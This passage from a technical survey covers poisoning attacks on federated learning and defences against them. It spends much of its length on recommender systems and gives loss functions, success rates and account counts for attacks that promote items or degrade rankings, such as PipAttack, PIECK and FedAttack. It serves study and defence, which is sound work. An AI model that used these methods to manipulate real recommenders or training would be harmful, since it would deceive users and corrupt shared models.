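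*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reduced both the data sent and the number of exchanges. Each client encrypts its update with a short key, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. A committee of clients then helps the server recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. Clients prove that they encrypted correctly and that each update's values and total length are within limits. Aggregation takes three rounds of communication, compared with 9 to 13 for the best earlier system with the same guarantees. Fewer rounds matter with phones because the server has to wait for slow devices in each one. The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may collude with some clients.

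The table compares the three systems. The researchers used different computers. The times for EIFFeL cover a complete round with 100 clients, while the times for the other two cover only the client's work.

| System | Values per update | Time | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, limit on length | 262,000 | 157 s | 75 MB |
| RoFL, sampled limit on each value | 262,000 | 9 s | 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13.3 MB |
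| EIFFeL | 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB |
| Armadillo | About 1,000 | 1.0 s | 166 KB |
| Armadillo | About 16,000 | 15 s | 660 KB |

Armadillo uses about 41 bytes per value at its largest size, compared with 13,000 for EIFFeL, but EIFFeL can run more kinds of checks. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and exclude large language models.

A valid proof of size limits how far a client can move the model in one round, but it does not reveal the client's intent. PoisonedFL, which defeated clipping, would also pass such a check. Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoors from one malicious client in every round, with the limit at 1.5 times the median length. A backdoor on ordinary 7s never reached 10% accuracy. One on European-style 7s, which few honest clients had, reached 50% after 75 rounds, and one on photographs of Southwest planes reached 50% after 500. The model also learned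 to assign a chosen label to images of random noise in fewer than 100 rounds. The researchers conclude that such attacks exploit a model's ability to learn rare cases, which it also needs for honest purposes.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions proofs that go beyond an update's size and show that a client carried out a training step correctly. These would rule out made-up updates, but a client could still train on false data.

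### Robust rules on hidden updates

Computers can in principle run Krum or a median on hidden updates through secure multi-party computation, in which they calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain why this is slow. An ordinary program comparing two numbers can stop at the first digit that differs, but a computation on hidden numbers must go through every digit, because stopping early would reveal where they differ. A median requires some form of sorting for every parameter, and sorting takes many such comparisons.

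BREA, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared with EIFFeL, runs Multi-Krum in this way. With updates of 1,000 values, BREA took roughly 12 seconds for 100 clients and over three minutes for 250, which was 5.2 and 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL. It also reveals the distance between every pair of updates, which shows whose data are similar. Even a perfectly private Multi-Krum would tend to reject clients with rare data.

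Lesaignoux and colleagues address the opposite problem, a server that cheats. Their server sees all the updates and removes those that point in an unusual direction. It then proves to clients and outside auditors that it applied this rule correctly, without revealing the updates or how many it rejected. In tests with poisoned updates, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes. The proofs prevent a server from secretly favouring one participant, but clients get no privacy from the server. The researchers left out this privacy because combining it with robustness and verification was too much for one paper.

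The server can also apply a robust rule to the sums of small groups. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes zPROBE, in which clients form clusters and each cluster submits a securely aggregated model. Grouping reduces the work of masking because clients need to share masks only within their own group. Dividing 6,500 phones into 500 groups of 13 cuts the number of pairs that share masks from about 21 million to 39,000.

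As with bucketing, one malicious client contaminates its whole group. With random groups of $g$ clients, the expected share of contaminated groups is $1-(1-p)^g$, where $p$ is the malicious fraction. A median of the group averages is reliable only if this share stays below one half, which limits groups to 68 members if 1% of all clients are malicious, 13 if 5% are, and three if 20% are. A sum over three clients offers little privacy, especially if two of them collude with the server.

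Grouping also makes subtle attacks harder to notice. Suppose an attacker shifts a parameter by two standard deviations of the honest updates. In the average of a group of ten clients, the shift is ten times smaller, while the honest variation is only about three times smaller. The shift is now about 0.6 standard deviations instead of two. Comparing group sums can reveal a problem in a group, but not which member caused it.

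### Trusted hardware and device attestation

Cryptographic proofs are unnecessary if clients can trust the machine that receives their updates. A trusted execution environment, the kind of server hardware Google's newer training system uses, can decrypt individual updates and run any detector on them while hiding them from the operator. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) lists three properties that make this possible. Confidentiality keeps the program's data secret, integrity prevents outsiders from altering the computation, and attestation proves which program is running.

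Attestation lets a phone check which program the server is running before it sends any data. The operator publishes the program so that outsiders can inspect it, along with a short code computed from the program that would change if anyone altered it. The server's hardware signs a statement containing the code of the program it is actually running, and the phone checks that the two codes match. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a design in which the phone can also restrict the server to a fixed set of approved operations.

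Trusted hardware requires much less of clients than secure multi-party computation does. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that it reduces their work and keeps the complexity constant. The protection slows the server somewhat, and the hardware can leak information. Guo and Paverd (2024), in *ExclaveFL*, point to side-channel attacks, which use indirect signs of a computation, such as its timing. If the program reports which clients it rejected, the operator also learns who has unusual data.

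Device attestation uses the same method to check the client. The server sends a fresh random number, and the device includes it in the signed statement so that an attacker cannot reuse an old statement. This can stop a modified app from sending made-up updates, but the certified app will still train on whatever its user types.

ExclaveFL extends attestation to the data's path through training. Each participant's machine produces a signed record of every step, from preparing the data to computing the update, and the records link into a history of the whole computation. Guo and Paverd use hardware that guarantees only integrity and holds no software secrets, which avoids the danger of leaks. A hospital could use this to prove that it trained on a particular set of scans and removed duplicates first. The record would still be valid if someone had mislabelled the scans beforehand.

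Attestation may also add little once the server limits the length of updates, because certified software would not stop attackers from altering their training data. In RoFL's tests on common inputs, attackers who could do only that reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of those who could send any update within the limit.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits how much the final model can depend on any one client, whether or not the server can see that client's update. The usual method clips each update to a maximum length $\tau$ and adds random noise to the sum. Training satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy for clients if, for any set of possible final models $S$,

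$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the whole training process, and $D$ and $D'$ are federations that differ only in whether one particular client takes part. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. The inequality is meant to protect privacy, but it also restricts an attacker. If training is unlikely to produce a harmful model without the malicious client, it remains unlikely to do so when that client takes part, whatever the client sends.

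To get a bound for $k$ colluding clients, one can add them one at a time and apply the inequality at each step:

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \leq e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

where $D_k$ is the federation with all $k$ malicious clients. The limit therefore weakens exponentially as the group grows. Suppose that without an attack there is a 0.1% chance that a keyboard model will suggest a certain fraudulent web address, and that $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. The table gives the highest chance that the guarantee allows.

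| Colluding clients | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.16% |
| 10 | No limit | 0.27% |
| 50 | No limit | 15% |
| 100 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means the bound exceeds 100%, not that the attack will succeed. If 1% of a million devices were malicious, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0007 for the bound to fall below 100%.

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot clip the updates itself, so clients have to clip their own and prove that they did. The 2023 survey of zero-knowledge proofs describes a scheme by Wang and others in which clients clip their models, add noise and masks, and prove that the clipped values are within range. But malicious clients might leave out their share of the noise. If 20% of clients did so, the variance of the total noise would be 20% lower than intended. According to *Securing Private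 Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, one advantage of trusted hardware is that the server can add the noise without this risk from Sybils.

The noise reduces the model's accuracy, and the loss depends on who adds the noise. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the noise in each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of $\tau$. In the average of 6,500 updates, the noise has a length of about $0.15\tau$, while the average update can be no longer than $\tau$. With 100 clients, the noise has a length of about $10\tau$, at least ten times that of the average update, although some of it cancels over many rounds. If each of the 6,500 phones instead added that much noise to its own update, to hide it from the server without secure aggregation, the noise in the average would have a length of about $12\tau$. Lycklama and colleagues consider adding noise on each phone impractical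 in many situations because the model loses so much accuracy.

Even when overall accuracy holds up, the model may learn less from small groups, because the bound applies to honest clients too. A bound that keeps five attackers from changing the keyboard's suggestions much also keeps five honest speakers of a rare dialect from teaching it their phrases.

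## Why unpopular items are weakly protected in federated recommenders

In a federated recommender, an attacker who controls one in every thousand accounts can send most of the updates for an obscure film. The malicious fraction $p$ is measured across all clients, but the model learns about each item only from the clients that have it in their training data, and very few may have an obscure film.

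Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this sparse aggregation in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*. In dense aggregation, every client can compute a useful gradient for every parameter, as with the weights of an image classifier. In a recommender with a scoring network, the network's weights are dense and the item embeddings are sparse.

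Robust rules such as the median must handle gradients that clients don't send. Suppose a federation has 990 honest and ten malicious clients, and eight of the honest ones have a certain film in their data. If the server counts every missing gradient as zero, the median for that film is zero whatever the attackers send, but the film's embedding never changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the rule to each item separately and use only the gradients that clients sent. The model can now learn the film's embedding, but ten of the film's 18 gradients are malicious. The server also has to see which client sent a gradient for which item, so it cannot use this method with ordinary secure aggregation.

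### The malicious share of a single item

Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose PIECK attack promotes chosen items, calculate the expected malicious share of the gradients for item $j$ as

$$s_j = \frac{p}{(1-p)\,p_j + p}$$

where $p_j$ is the chance that an honest client has the item in its training data. The formula assumes that every malicious client sends a gradient for the item whenever the server samples it. It has the same form as the earlier formula for attackers who are available more often than honest phones, because having the item is another condition that honest clients may not meet.

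If attackers make up $p$ = 0.1% of clients, they send 0.33% of the gradients for a film that 30% of honest clients have. Their share rises to 9% for a film that 1% of honest clients have, and to 67% for one that only 0.05% have.

The median needs $s_j$ to stay below one half, which means

$$p_j > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude from this that the median cannot protect a recommender. They set $p$ = 50%, the limit that the median tolerates in ordinary federated learning, and find that $p_j$ would have to exceed 1. But the median fails at 50% for any model, dense or sparse, so their calculation doesn't show that it fails against smaller attacks. If 5% of clients are malicious, the median works for items that more than 5.3% of honest clients have. If 0.1% are malicious, the threshold is 0.1%.

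An item can reach the threshold even if few people have chosen it, because clients also train on a sample of unseen items, which they label 0. If client $i$ has $n_i$ of the $m$ items in its history and samples $q$ unseen items for each of them, the chance that it samples a particular unseen item is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{q\,n_i}{m - n_i}$$

The PIECK experiments mostly used $q$ = 1. The table uses this value for an item that no honest user has chosen, the worst case, and assumes every client has a history of average length. MovieLens contains film ratings, and Steam is a platform for video games. The last column gives the malicious fraction at which attackers would send half of the item's gradients.

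| Dataset | Items | Average history | $p_j$ | Malicious share if $p$ = 5% | Limit for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1,682 | 106 | 6.7% | 44% | 6.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | 3,706 | 166 | 4.7% | 53% | 4.5% |
| Steam | 5,134 | 31 | 0.6% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 11,797 | 10 | 0.09% | 98% | 0.09% |

The weakness therefore depends heavily on the dataset. On MovieLens-100K, honest clients outnumber a 5% attacker on every film. A music shop with a large catalogue and short customer histories has almost no protection for its least popular albums, and large commercial catalogues are probably closer to the music shop than to MovieLens-100K.

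The PIECK experiments support this reading for the dot-product design. On MovieLens-100K with 5% of clients malicious, the stronger version of the attack put the promoted film in the top ten for 93% of the users who had not already seen it, a measure called the exposure ratio (ER@10). The median reduced this to 0%. The trimmed mean reduced it only to 49%, probably because it removed 5% of the values at each end while attackers could supply up to 44% of the film's gradients. A server that sets its trimming rate to the malicious share of all clients trims too little for unpopular items.

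The median's success is slightly surprising, because the formula gives only the average malicious share, which varies between rounds. The server sampled 256 clients per round, so for a film that nobody has chosen, malicious gradients would outnumber honest ones in about a fifth of rounds. With a neural scoring network, the median failed completely and the exposure ratio stayed at 100%. The formula cannot explain this difference, because the film's malicious share is the same in both designs. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that a learned scoring function is easier to poison.

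### Attacking most of the catalogue at once

An attacker who wants to ruin the recommender, instead of promoting one item, can exploit the same weakness across the catalogue. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues calculate how many items are vulnerable. Suppose an aggregation rule has breakdown point $\alpha$, the attacker controls $\tilde n$ clients, and $d$ honest clients send gradients for an item. The rule fails for that item when

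$$\frac{\tilde n}{d + \tilde n} > \alpha, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde n$$

The median has $\alpha = 1/2$, so the attacker wins on any item where malicious clients outnumber honest ones. Bulyan's breakdown point is about a quarter, so the attacker wins on any item with fewer than $3\tilde n$ honest gradients.

Popularity usually follows a long-tailed distribution, with a few hits and many items that hardly anyone chooses. If the share of items with $x$ interactions is $Cx^{-\beta}$, a power law, then the share of items that the attacker can break is at least

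$$1 - \frac{C}{\beta-1}\left(\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,\tilde n}\right)^{\beta-1}$$

With $\beta$ = 2 and $C$ = 1, this is $1 - 1/\tilde n$ for the median, so ten malicious clients could break 90% of the catalogue.

On Steam, which has 3,753 users, an attacker with 5% of all clients has 197 accounts and can send 197 gradients for every game. About 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions. Comparing these numbers overstates the attacker's share of the gradients, because honest clients also send gradients for unseen items that they sample. If they sample one item per interaction, each Steam game would get about 22 extra honest gradients, which changes little. Each MovieLens-1M film would get about 280, nearly as many as the 317 that a 5% attacker can send. The attacker would then have a majority only on films with fewer than about 36 interactions, rather than on all those with fewer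 than 317.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of attacker that differ in what they know and how many items each malicious client alters. Attackers who can see the honest gradients send the opposite of their sum, divided among the malicious clients. The others all send the same random noise. In the limited versions, no malicious client alters more items than the most active honest client has, so that a check on activity would not reveal it. These clients concentrate on popular items, which have more honest gradients to overcome.

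The table shows how often a film or game the user chose appeared in the top ten when the model ranked it against 100 random others. Guessing would give about 10%. The server used no defence, and 3% of clients were malicious.

| Attacker | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.3% | 69.3% |
| Sees honest gradients, alters all items | 9.4% | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| Sees honest gradients, alters a limited number | 10.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% |
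| Sends noise, alters all items | 16.0% | 19.4% | 3.2% |
| Sends noise, alters a limited number | 21.6% | 21.4% | 8.3% |

These losses are large, but they are weak evidence about sparse aggregation, because a server without a defence has no protection even when aggregation is dense. With no defence on MovieLens-100K, a single malicious client that saw the honest gradients and altered every item reduced the hit rate to 10.0%. When the server used the median, the same client lowered the hit rate by less than 1% in relative terms.

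The runs that used the median are a better test, especially those in which the attackers sent random noise for every item. If honest clients sampled one unseen item per interaction, the limits calculated above should roughly predict when the median fails.

| Dataset | Predicted limit | Fall in hit rate, 5% malicious | Fall in hit rate, 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 6.3% | 6% | 94% |
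| MovieLens-1M | 4.5% | 81% | 90% |
| Steam | 0.6% | 89% | 83% |

The results fit the prediction well. On MovieLens-100K, the median withstood the attack when 5% of clients were malicious but failed at 10%. On the other two datasets, it failed at 5%. Three datasets are not many, but the pattern suggests that the sampled unseen items protect unpopular films until the attacker outnumbers them.

The noise also hurts popular items, although the attacker may have no majority on them. An unpopular film with a large random embedding gets an extremely high score for some users and an extremely low one for others. Where its score is high, it pushes better films down the list. This probably explains why the hit rate on MovieLens-100K fell to 2.3%, well below what random guessing would achieve.

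Attackers who saw the honest gradients did not need a majority to do damage. With 3% of clients malicious, below the predicted limit for both MovieLens datasets, they lowered the hit rate under median aggregation by 29% on MovieLens-100K and 82% on MovieLens-1M. Honest users' gradients for the same film point in many directions, so a large minority pushing one way can reverse the sign of the median, as in the earlier attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates. Random noise has no consistent direction, so it cannot exploit this spread. The formula therefore shows where an attacker can take over an item completely, but an item below the limit is not necessarily safe.

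The median made the informed attack more damaging in some cases. On MovieLens-1M with 3% of clients malicious, the hit rate was 8.4% with the median and 16.8% without it. Under plain summation, the malicious gradients cancel the honest ones and training on those items stalls, whereas a median that selects a malicious gradient moves the item in the wrong direction. Clipping long updates worked much better in this test, with a hit rate of 43.1%, but on Steam it reached only 12.9%. Even without an attack, the median lowered Steam's hit rate from 69% to about 50%.

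A scoring model that all clients help train does not solve the problem either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also attacked a recommender based on such a model, a graph neural network, and its performance fell sharply even when the attackers altered only item embeddings.

### Untargeted attacks that look like ordinary users

Data poisoners can also degrade a recommender. In *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), malicious clients reverse their users' apparent tastes. Each client labels the items closest to its user's embedding as disliked and the most distant items as liked. Its gradients cover only a few items, like an honest client's, so the server cannot identify the client by the number of items it changes.

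The next table shows the loss in HR@5, the share of users whose next choice ranks in the top five of the entire catalogue. Beauty is a dataset of Amazon purchases with only 8.8 interactions per user. One of the two models scores items with a small neural network, and the other, BERT4Rec, also uses the order of a user's history.

| Dataset and model | 1% malicious | 2% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
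| MovieLens-1M, scoring network | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 7% | 12% | 17% |
| Beauty, scoring network | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 14% | 17% | 23% |

The losses were somewhat larger on the dataset with shorter histories, which fits the idea that attackers there face fewer honest gradients per item. Simply swapping the labels had almost no effect when 1% of clients were malicious, and sometimes slightly improved the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that a few wrong labels make the model more robust to the noise in real users' behaviour. In FedAttack, malicious clients always choose the items on which a wrong label does the most harm, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

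None of the five robust aggregation rules that Wu and colleagues tried stopped the attack. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum reduced accuracy so much that using them could be worse than having no defence against some of the attacks. They also trained a detector on examples of the malicious gradients. This gave the server far more knowledge than it would normally have, but the detector still had trouble recognising them. Honest users with short and varied histories produce gradients similar to the malicious ones, and most of the outliers during training came from honest clients.

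Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, did more damage by crafting the gradients directly. Their attack divides the items into clusters and pulls each item toward the centre of its cluster. If $\mathbf{c}_k$ is the centre of cluster $C_k$, the malicious clients try to minimise

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j \in C_k}\lVert \mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2$$

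Items with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score, so the model can no longer rank them. In the earlier example, film A at (0.8, 0.2) scored 0.9 for a user at (1, 0.5), and film B at (0.3, 0.6) scored 0.6. If the attack moves both films halfway to their shared centre, the scores become 0.825 and 0.675. If it moves them all the way to the centre, both score 0.75, and the device shows them in an arbitrary order.

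With 1% of clients malicious, HR@5 fell by 31% on MovieLens-1M and 34% on Gowalla, a record of places people visited. With 0.5% malicious, it still fell by 15% on MovieLens-1M. For a model that also uses the order of the history, 1% malicious clients reduced HR@5 by 39% on MovieLens-1M and 32% on Gowalla. The attackers don't need to know the honest clients' gradients or the aggregation rule, and they keep each item's gradient to a normal length, which helps them get past clipping.

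Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found the same attack almost harmless on MovieLens-1M. With 3% of clients malicious, HR@5 fell only from 31.2% to 30.3%. They ranked each test film against 100 others instead of the whole catalogue, so merging similar films would make less difference. The training method may also matter. Yu and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and can amplify small gradients, while the other group used ordinary gradient descent. A claim that 1% of clients can remove a third of a recommender's accuracy therefore holds only for particular models and measurements.

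Mi and colleagues describe another untargeted attack, UA-FedRec, in which malicious participants also gain weight by reporting false interaction counts. Weighting all participants equally would remove this advantage, but malicious participants could still supply most of the gradients for an unpopular item.

### Defences designed for recommenders

One way to protect unpopular items is to have honest clients sample more unseen ones, which raises $p_j$. On Steam, each client would need about nine unseen games for every game in its history before honest gradients outnumbered those of a 5% attacker on every game. On Amazon Digital Music, it would need about 60 unseen items for each one in its history. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that recommendations on MovieLens-100K became markedly worse once clients sampled about 11 unseen films per interaction. The extra gradients also push an obscure album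 away from users who have merely never heard of it, because they all carry the label 0.

Yu and colleagues designed a defence called UNION against their own attack. Honest clients train on an additional task that spreads the item embeddings evenly through the available space. For each update, the server then calculates how far apart the items would be if it applied that update alone. If these distances fall into two distinct groups, the server discards the updates that produced the smaller group.

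When 5% of clients were malicious and there was no defence, the clustering attack lowered HR@5 on MovieLens-1M by 45%. UNION limited the loss to 7% when combined with Multi-Krum and 6% when combined with clipping. Yu and colleagues also tested an attacker who performed the extra task to avoid detection. This attack had almost no effect, because the task spreads items out while the attack tries to pull them together.

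UNION compares whole updates, so the relevant malicious share is $p$ rather than the much larger share on an unpopular item. This helps against attacks that alter much of the catalogue. But an attacker who moves only one film barely changes the average distance between items and would probably pass the check. UNION also requires the server to see individual updates.

A defence from 2025 judges updates by whether they improve the model. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending federated recommender systems against untargeted attacks*, base their method, ConDA, on the Shapley value. This measure from game theory gives each participant the average change in the group's result when that participant joins, taken over all possible orders of joining:

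$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ clients, and $v(S)$ is the quality of a model built from the updates of the clients in $S$.

Suppose two honest clients each produce a model with a 20% hit rate alone, and a model with a 30% hit rate together. A malicious client's model has a 0% hit rate alone, and adding the client lowers the hit rate from 20% to 10% with one honest client and from 30% to 24% with both. The malicious client is equally likely to join first, second or third, so its Shapley value is (0 − 10 − 6)/3, or about −5.3 percentage points. Each honest client's Shapley value is about +14.7 percentage points.

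Calculating each client's contribution exactly requires a model for every possible subset of clients, which is impossible for a large federation, and the server has no data on which to test the models. ConDA therefore has the clients estimate the contributions approximately on their own data. The server combines the estimates by majority vote, so that a few dishonest clients cannot decide the result. It then builds a global model that gives more influence to useful contributions, using knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the predictions of others. In tests on data from a film service and a music service, ConDA outperformed existing robust aggregation rules against untargeted attacks.

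Because all clients can vote on each other's contributions, a small fraction of malicious clients has only a small share of the votes, even if they send most of the gradients for certain items. But the method relies on measurable harm to overall performance. If a malicious client ruins the embedding of one obscure film, most voters have no data about that film, so their estimates of the client's contribution would hardly change.

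## How malicious accounts promote items to other users

An attacker who promotes a single film to every user barely changes a recommender's overall accuracy. If the film takes one of the ten places in each user's list, the other nine items can stay. This leaves little overall harm for a defence such as ConDA to detect.

Researchers measure the success of such an attack by the exposure ratio, the share of eligible users whose top $K$ recommendations contain the attacker's item. For item $j$ it is

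$$\text{ER}_j@K = \frac{|\{i \in U : j \in \text{Top}_K(i)\}|}{|\{i \in U : x_{ij} = 0\}|}$$

$U$ is the set of honest users, $\text{Top}_K(i)$ is the list of $K$ items that user $i$'s device recommends, and $x_{ij} = 0$ means user $i$ has not yet interacted with item $j$. Suppose 40 of 1,000 honest users have already seen a film, and it appears in the top ten for 240 of the other 960. Its ER@10 is 240/960, or 25%. For an unpopular item that nobody is promoting, the ratio is usually close to 0%. A high ratio means people see the item, though they may not watch or buy it.

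ER@K changes in jumps. A film that climbs from rank 500 to rank 11 has the same ER@10 as before, so the ratio has no slope for an attacker to follow. Attackers raise the item's predicted scores instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who developed PIECK, write the ideal loss for one promoted item as

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U}\log \hat{x}_{ij}$$

where $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the score as a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss depends on every honest user's embedding, which the attacker cannot see. Promotion attacks differ mainly in what they use as a substitute. An attacker who wants to bury a rival's item can reverse the objective. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, note that demotion works in an analogous way.

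### Fake ratings and crafted updates

In a recommender that trains on a central server, an attacker's accounts can only supply false histories. In the simplest attack, each fake account likes the promoted item and some random others. Another attack replaces the random items with popular ones, so that the model associates the promoted item with things most people like. A bandwagon attack uses a few popular items and some random ones. In more refined attacks, attackers design the false histories by studying those of real users, which a federated client cannot see.

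Malicious clients in a federation can also use false histories, but as the earlier film example showed, an account that trains honestly on false data can push an item only along its own user embedding, and only by a limited amount. Crafted updates avoid both restrictions. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, using data from the review site Yelp and plain averaging, and promoting the least popular item. The table gives ER@5, with their own attack, PoisonFRS, in the last column.

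| Malicious fraction | Fake ratings, random items | Fake ratings, hits | Fake ratings, bandwagon | Crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 77% |
| 1% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 75% |
| 5% | 1% | 18% | 43% | 80% |
| 10% | 1% | 23% | 62% | 81% |

The dataset has 14,575 users, so 0.5% is about 73 accounts and 10% is nearly 1,500. Fake ratings had a large effect only when the attacker controlled hundreds of accounts, but they still matter because anyone with an unmodified app can submit them.

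### Where to move the item

In the dot-product design, a shift of $\delta$ changes user $i$'s score by $\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \delta$, so the average score rises fastest when the item moves in the direction of the average user embedding. For example, suppose three users have embeddings (1, 0.5), (0.8, 0.9) and (−0.5, 1). The shift of (0.4, 0.1) from the earlier example lowered the third user's score by 0.1, but a shift of similar length, (0.2, 0.4), raises the three scores by 0.4, 0.52 and 0.3.

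An attacker who cannot see the user embeddings has two main ways to find a direction that moves the promoted item's embedding toward higher scores for many users. One is to make the item's embedding resemble those of popular items. Training gives popular items embeddings that score well with many users, so an obscure item with nearly the same embedding will score well too. The other is to invent user embeddings that resemble the real ones and compute the gradient as if they were real. In the dot-product design, both methods should push the item in roughly the same direction if the attacker's guesses are good.

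### From public charts to the model itself

PipAttack imitates hits and takes its information about popularity from outside the federation. Music services publish charts and shops display sales figures, so an attacker can often learn which items are popular without seeing anyone's history. The attacker trains a small classifier to predict an item's popularity level from its embedding. The malicious clients then minimise

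$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pop}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term is low when the item scores well with the malicious accounts themselves. The second is low when the classifier mistakes the item for a hit, and the third when the malicious updates stay close to the ones the same clients would have sent honestly.

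Zhang, Huang and colleagues got the least popular item into every user's top five with 10% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M (roughly 600 accounts) and 5% on a dataset of Amazon phone accessories (roughly 660). These were the smallest fractions they tested, so the attack might work with fewer accounts. With 20% malicious on MovieLens-1M, the item still reached every user's top five when the system used Bulyan or the trimmed mean as a defense. The attack also worked without its popularity term but took longer, which suggests that the term mainly saves time when the attacker has many accounts.

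FedRecAttack estimates user embeddings from real interactions that some users have made public. Yin and colleagues found that on Steam it reached 91% of users when 0.1% of accounts, or about four, were malicious, but none when 0.05% were. The attack depends heavily on the public data. When Zhang, Li and colleagues withheld the interactions, it did not help the promoted item at all, even with 5% of clients malicious.

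Rong, He and Chen, in *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios*, dropped the need for outside information. Their first attack, A-ra, draws $n$ random vectors $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_1, \dots, \hat{\mathbf{p}}_n$ from a normal distribution to stand in for users, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} -\log \Psi(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_k, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

where $\Psi$ is the scoring network. Their second attack, A-hum, addresses honest users who happen to have sampled the promoted item as an unseen one. These users label it 0, so their updates push against the attack. A-hum first adjusts the random vectors until the model predicts that such users would dislike the item, and then raises the item's score for exactly those vectors.

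Random user vectors work poorly in the dot-product design because they point equally in all directions. Any shift in the item's vector raises its score for about half of them and lowers it for the other half. If a learned network computes the scores, the attacker can also send updates that change the network itself, so that it gives the item a high score for almost any user.

In *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems*, Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) replaced the random vectors with synthetic users. In their attack, PSMU, a malicious client picks random items as a false history and trains a user embedding on it. Synthetic users get much the same recommendations as real users because recommenders favour popular items for nearly everyone. On MovieLens-1M, the model's top ten items for synthetic users and its top ten for real users had a similarity of 0.82, the value for two lists that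 share nine of their ten items. On Amazon Digital Music, the two lists were identical.

The client then tries to move the promoted item $t$ above the competition by minimising

$$\sum_{j \in C_i}\sigma(\hat{x}_{ij} - \hat{x}_{it})$$

The set $C_i$ contains the items the model currently recommends to synthetic user $i$, together with close substitutes for the promoted item. Each term approaches zero once the promoted item clearly outscores a competitor. The client generates a new history every time it takes part, so a few accounts can represent many kinds of user.

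With 0.1% of clients malicious, the PSMU attack put the least popular items into every user's top five recommendations within three passes of training. That fraction is six accounts on MovieLens-1M and 16 on Amazon Digital Music. On MovieLens-1M, three accounts were enough against a recommender that used a neural scoring network, and two were enough against one that used a graph model.

PIECK, an attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues, identifies popular items from changes in the global model, so an attacker who can observe those changes does not need PipAttack's charts. Many clients train on a popular item in every round, so its embedding keeps moving after those of unpopular items have settled. A malicious client can compare successive global models and record the distance $\lVert \mathbf{v}_j^{r+1} - \mathbf{v}_j^{r} \rVert$ that each item's embedding moves between rounds. By the twentieth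 round on MovieLens-100K, most of the 50 items whose embeddings moved furthest were popular.

PIECK comes in two versions. One increases the cosine similarity between the promoted item and popular items, so that their embeddings point in similar directions. The other treats the popular items' embeddings as if they belonged to users and raises the promoted item's score for these simulated users. This works because training pulls the embeddings of popular items and users toward each other. The table compares the ER@10 of both versions with that of the attacks by Rong and colleagues, in the dot-product design with 5% of clients malicious.

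| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Amazon Digital Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ra | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| A-hum | 31% | 13% | 27% |
| PIECK, imitating hits | 87% | 90% | 50% |
| PIECK, hits in place of users | 93% | 98% | 72% |

Imitating popular items became less effective as training went on, because the model learned individual tastes and no longer recommended those items to everyone. With a neural scoring network, A-hum and both versions of PIECK reached all users of MovieLens-100K. The attacks hardly changed accuracy. On MovieLens-1M, the hit rate in the dot-product design was 61.3% without an attack and 61.0% under the stronger version of PIECK.

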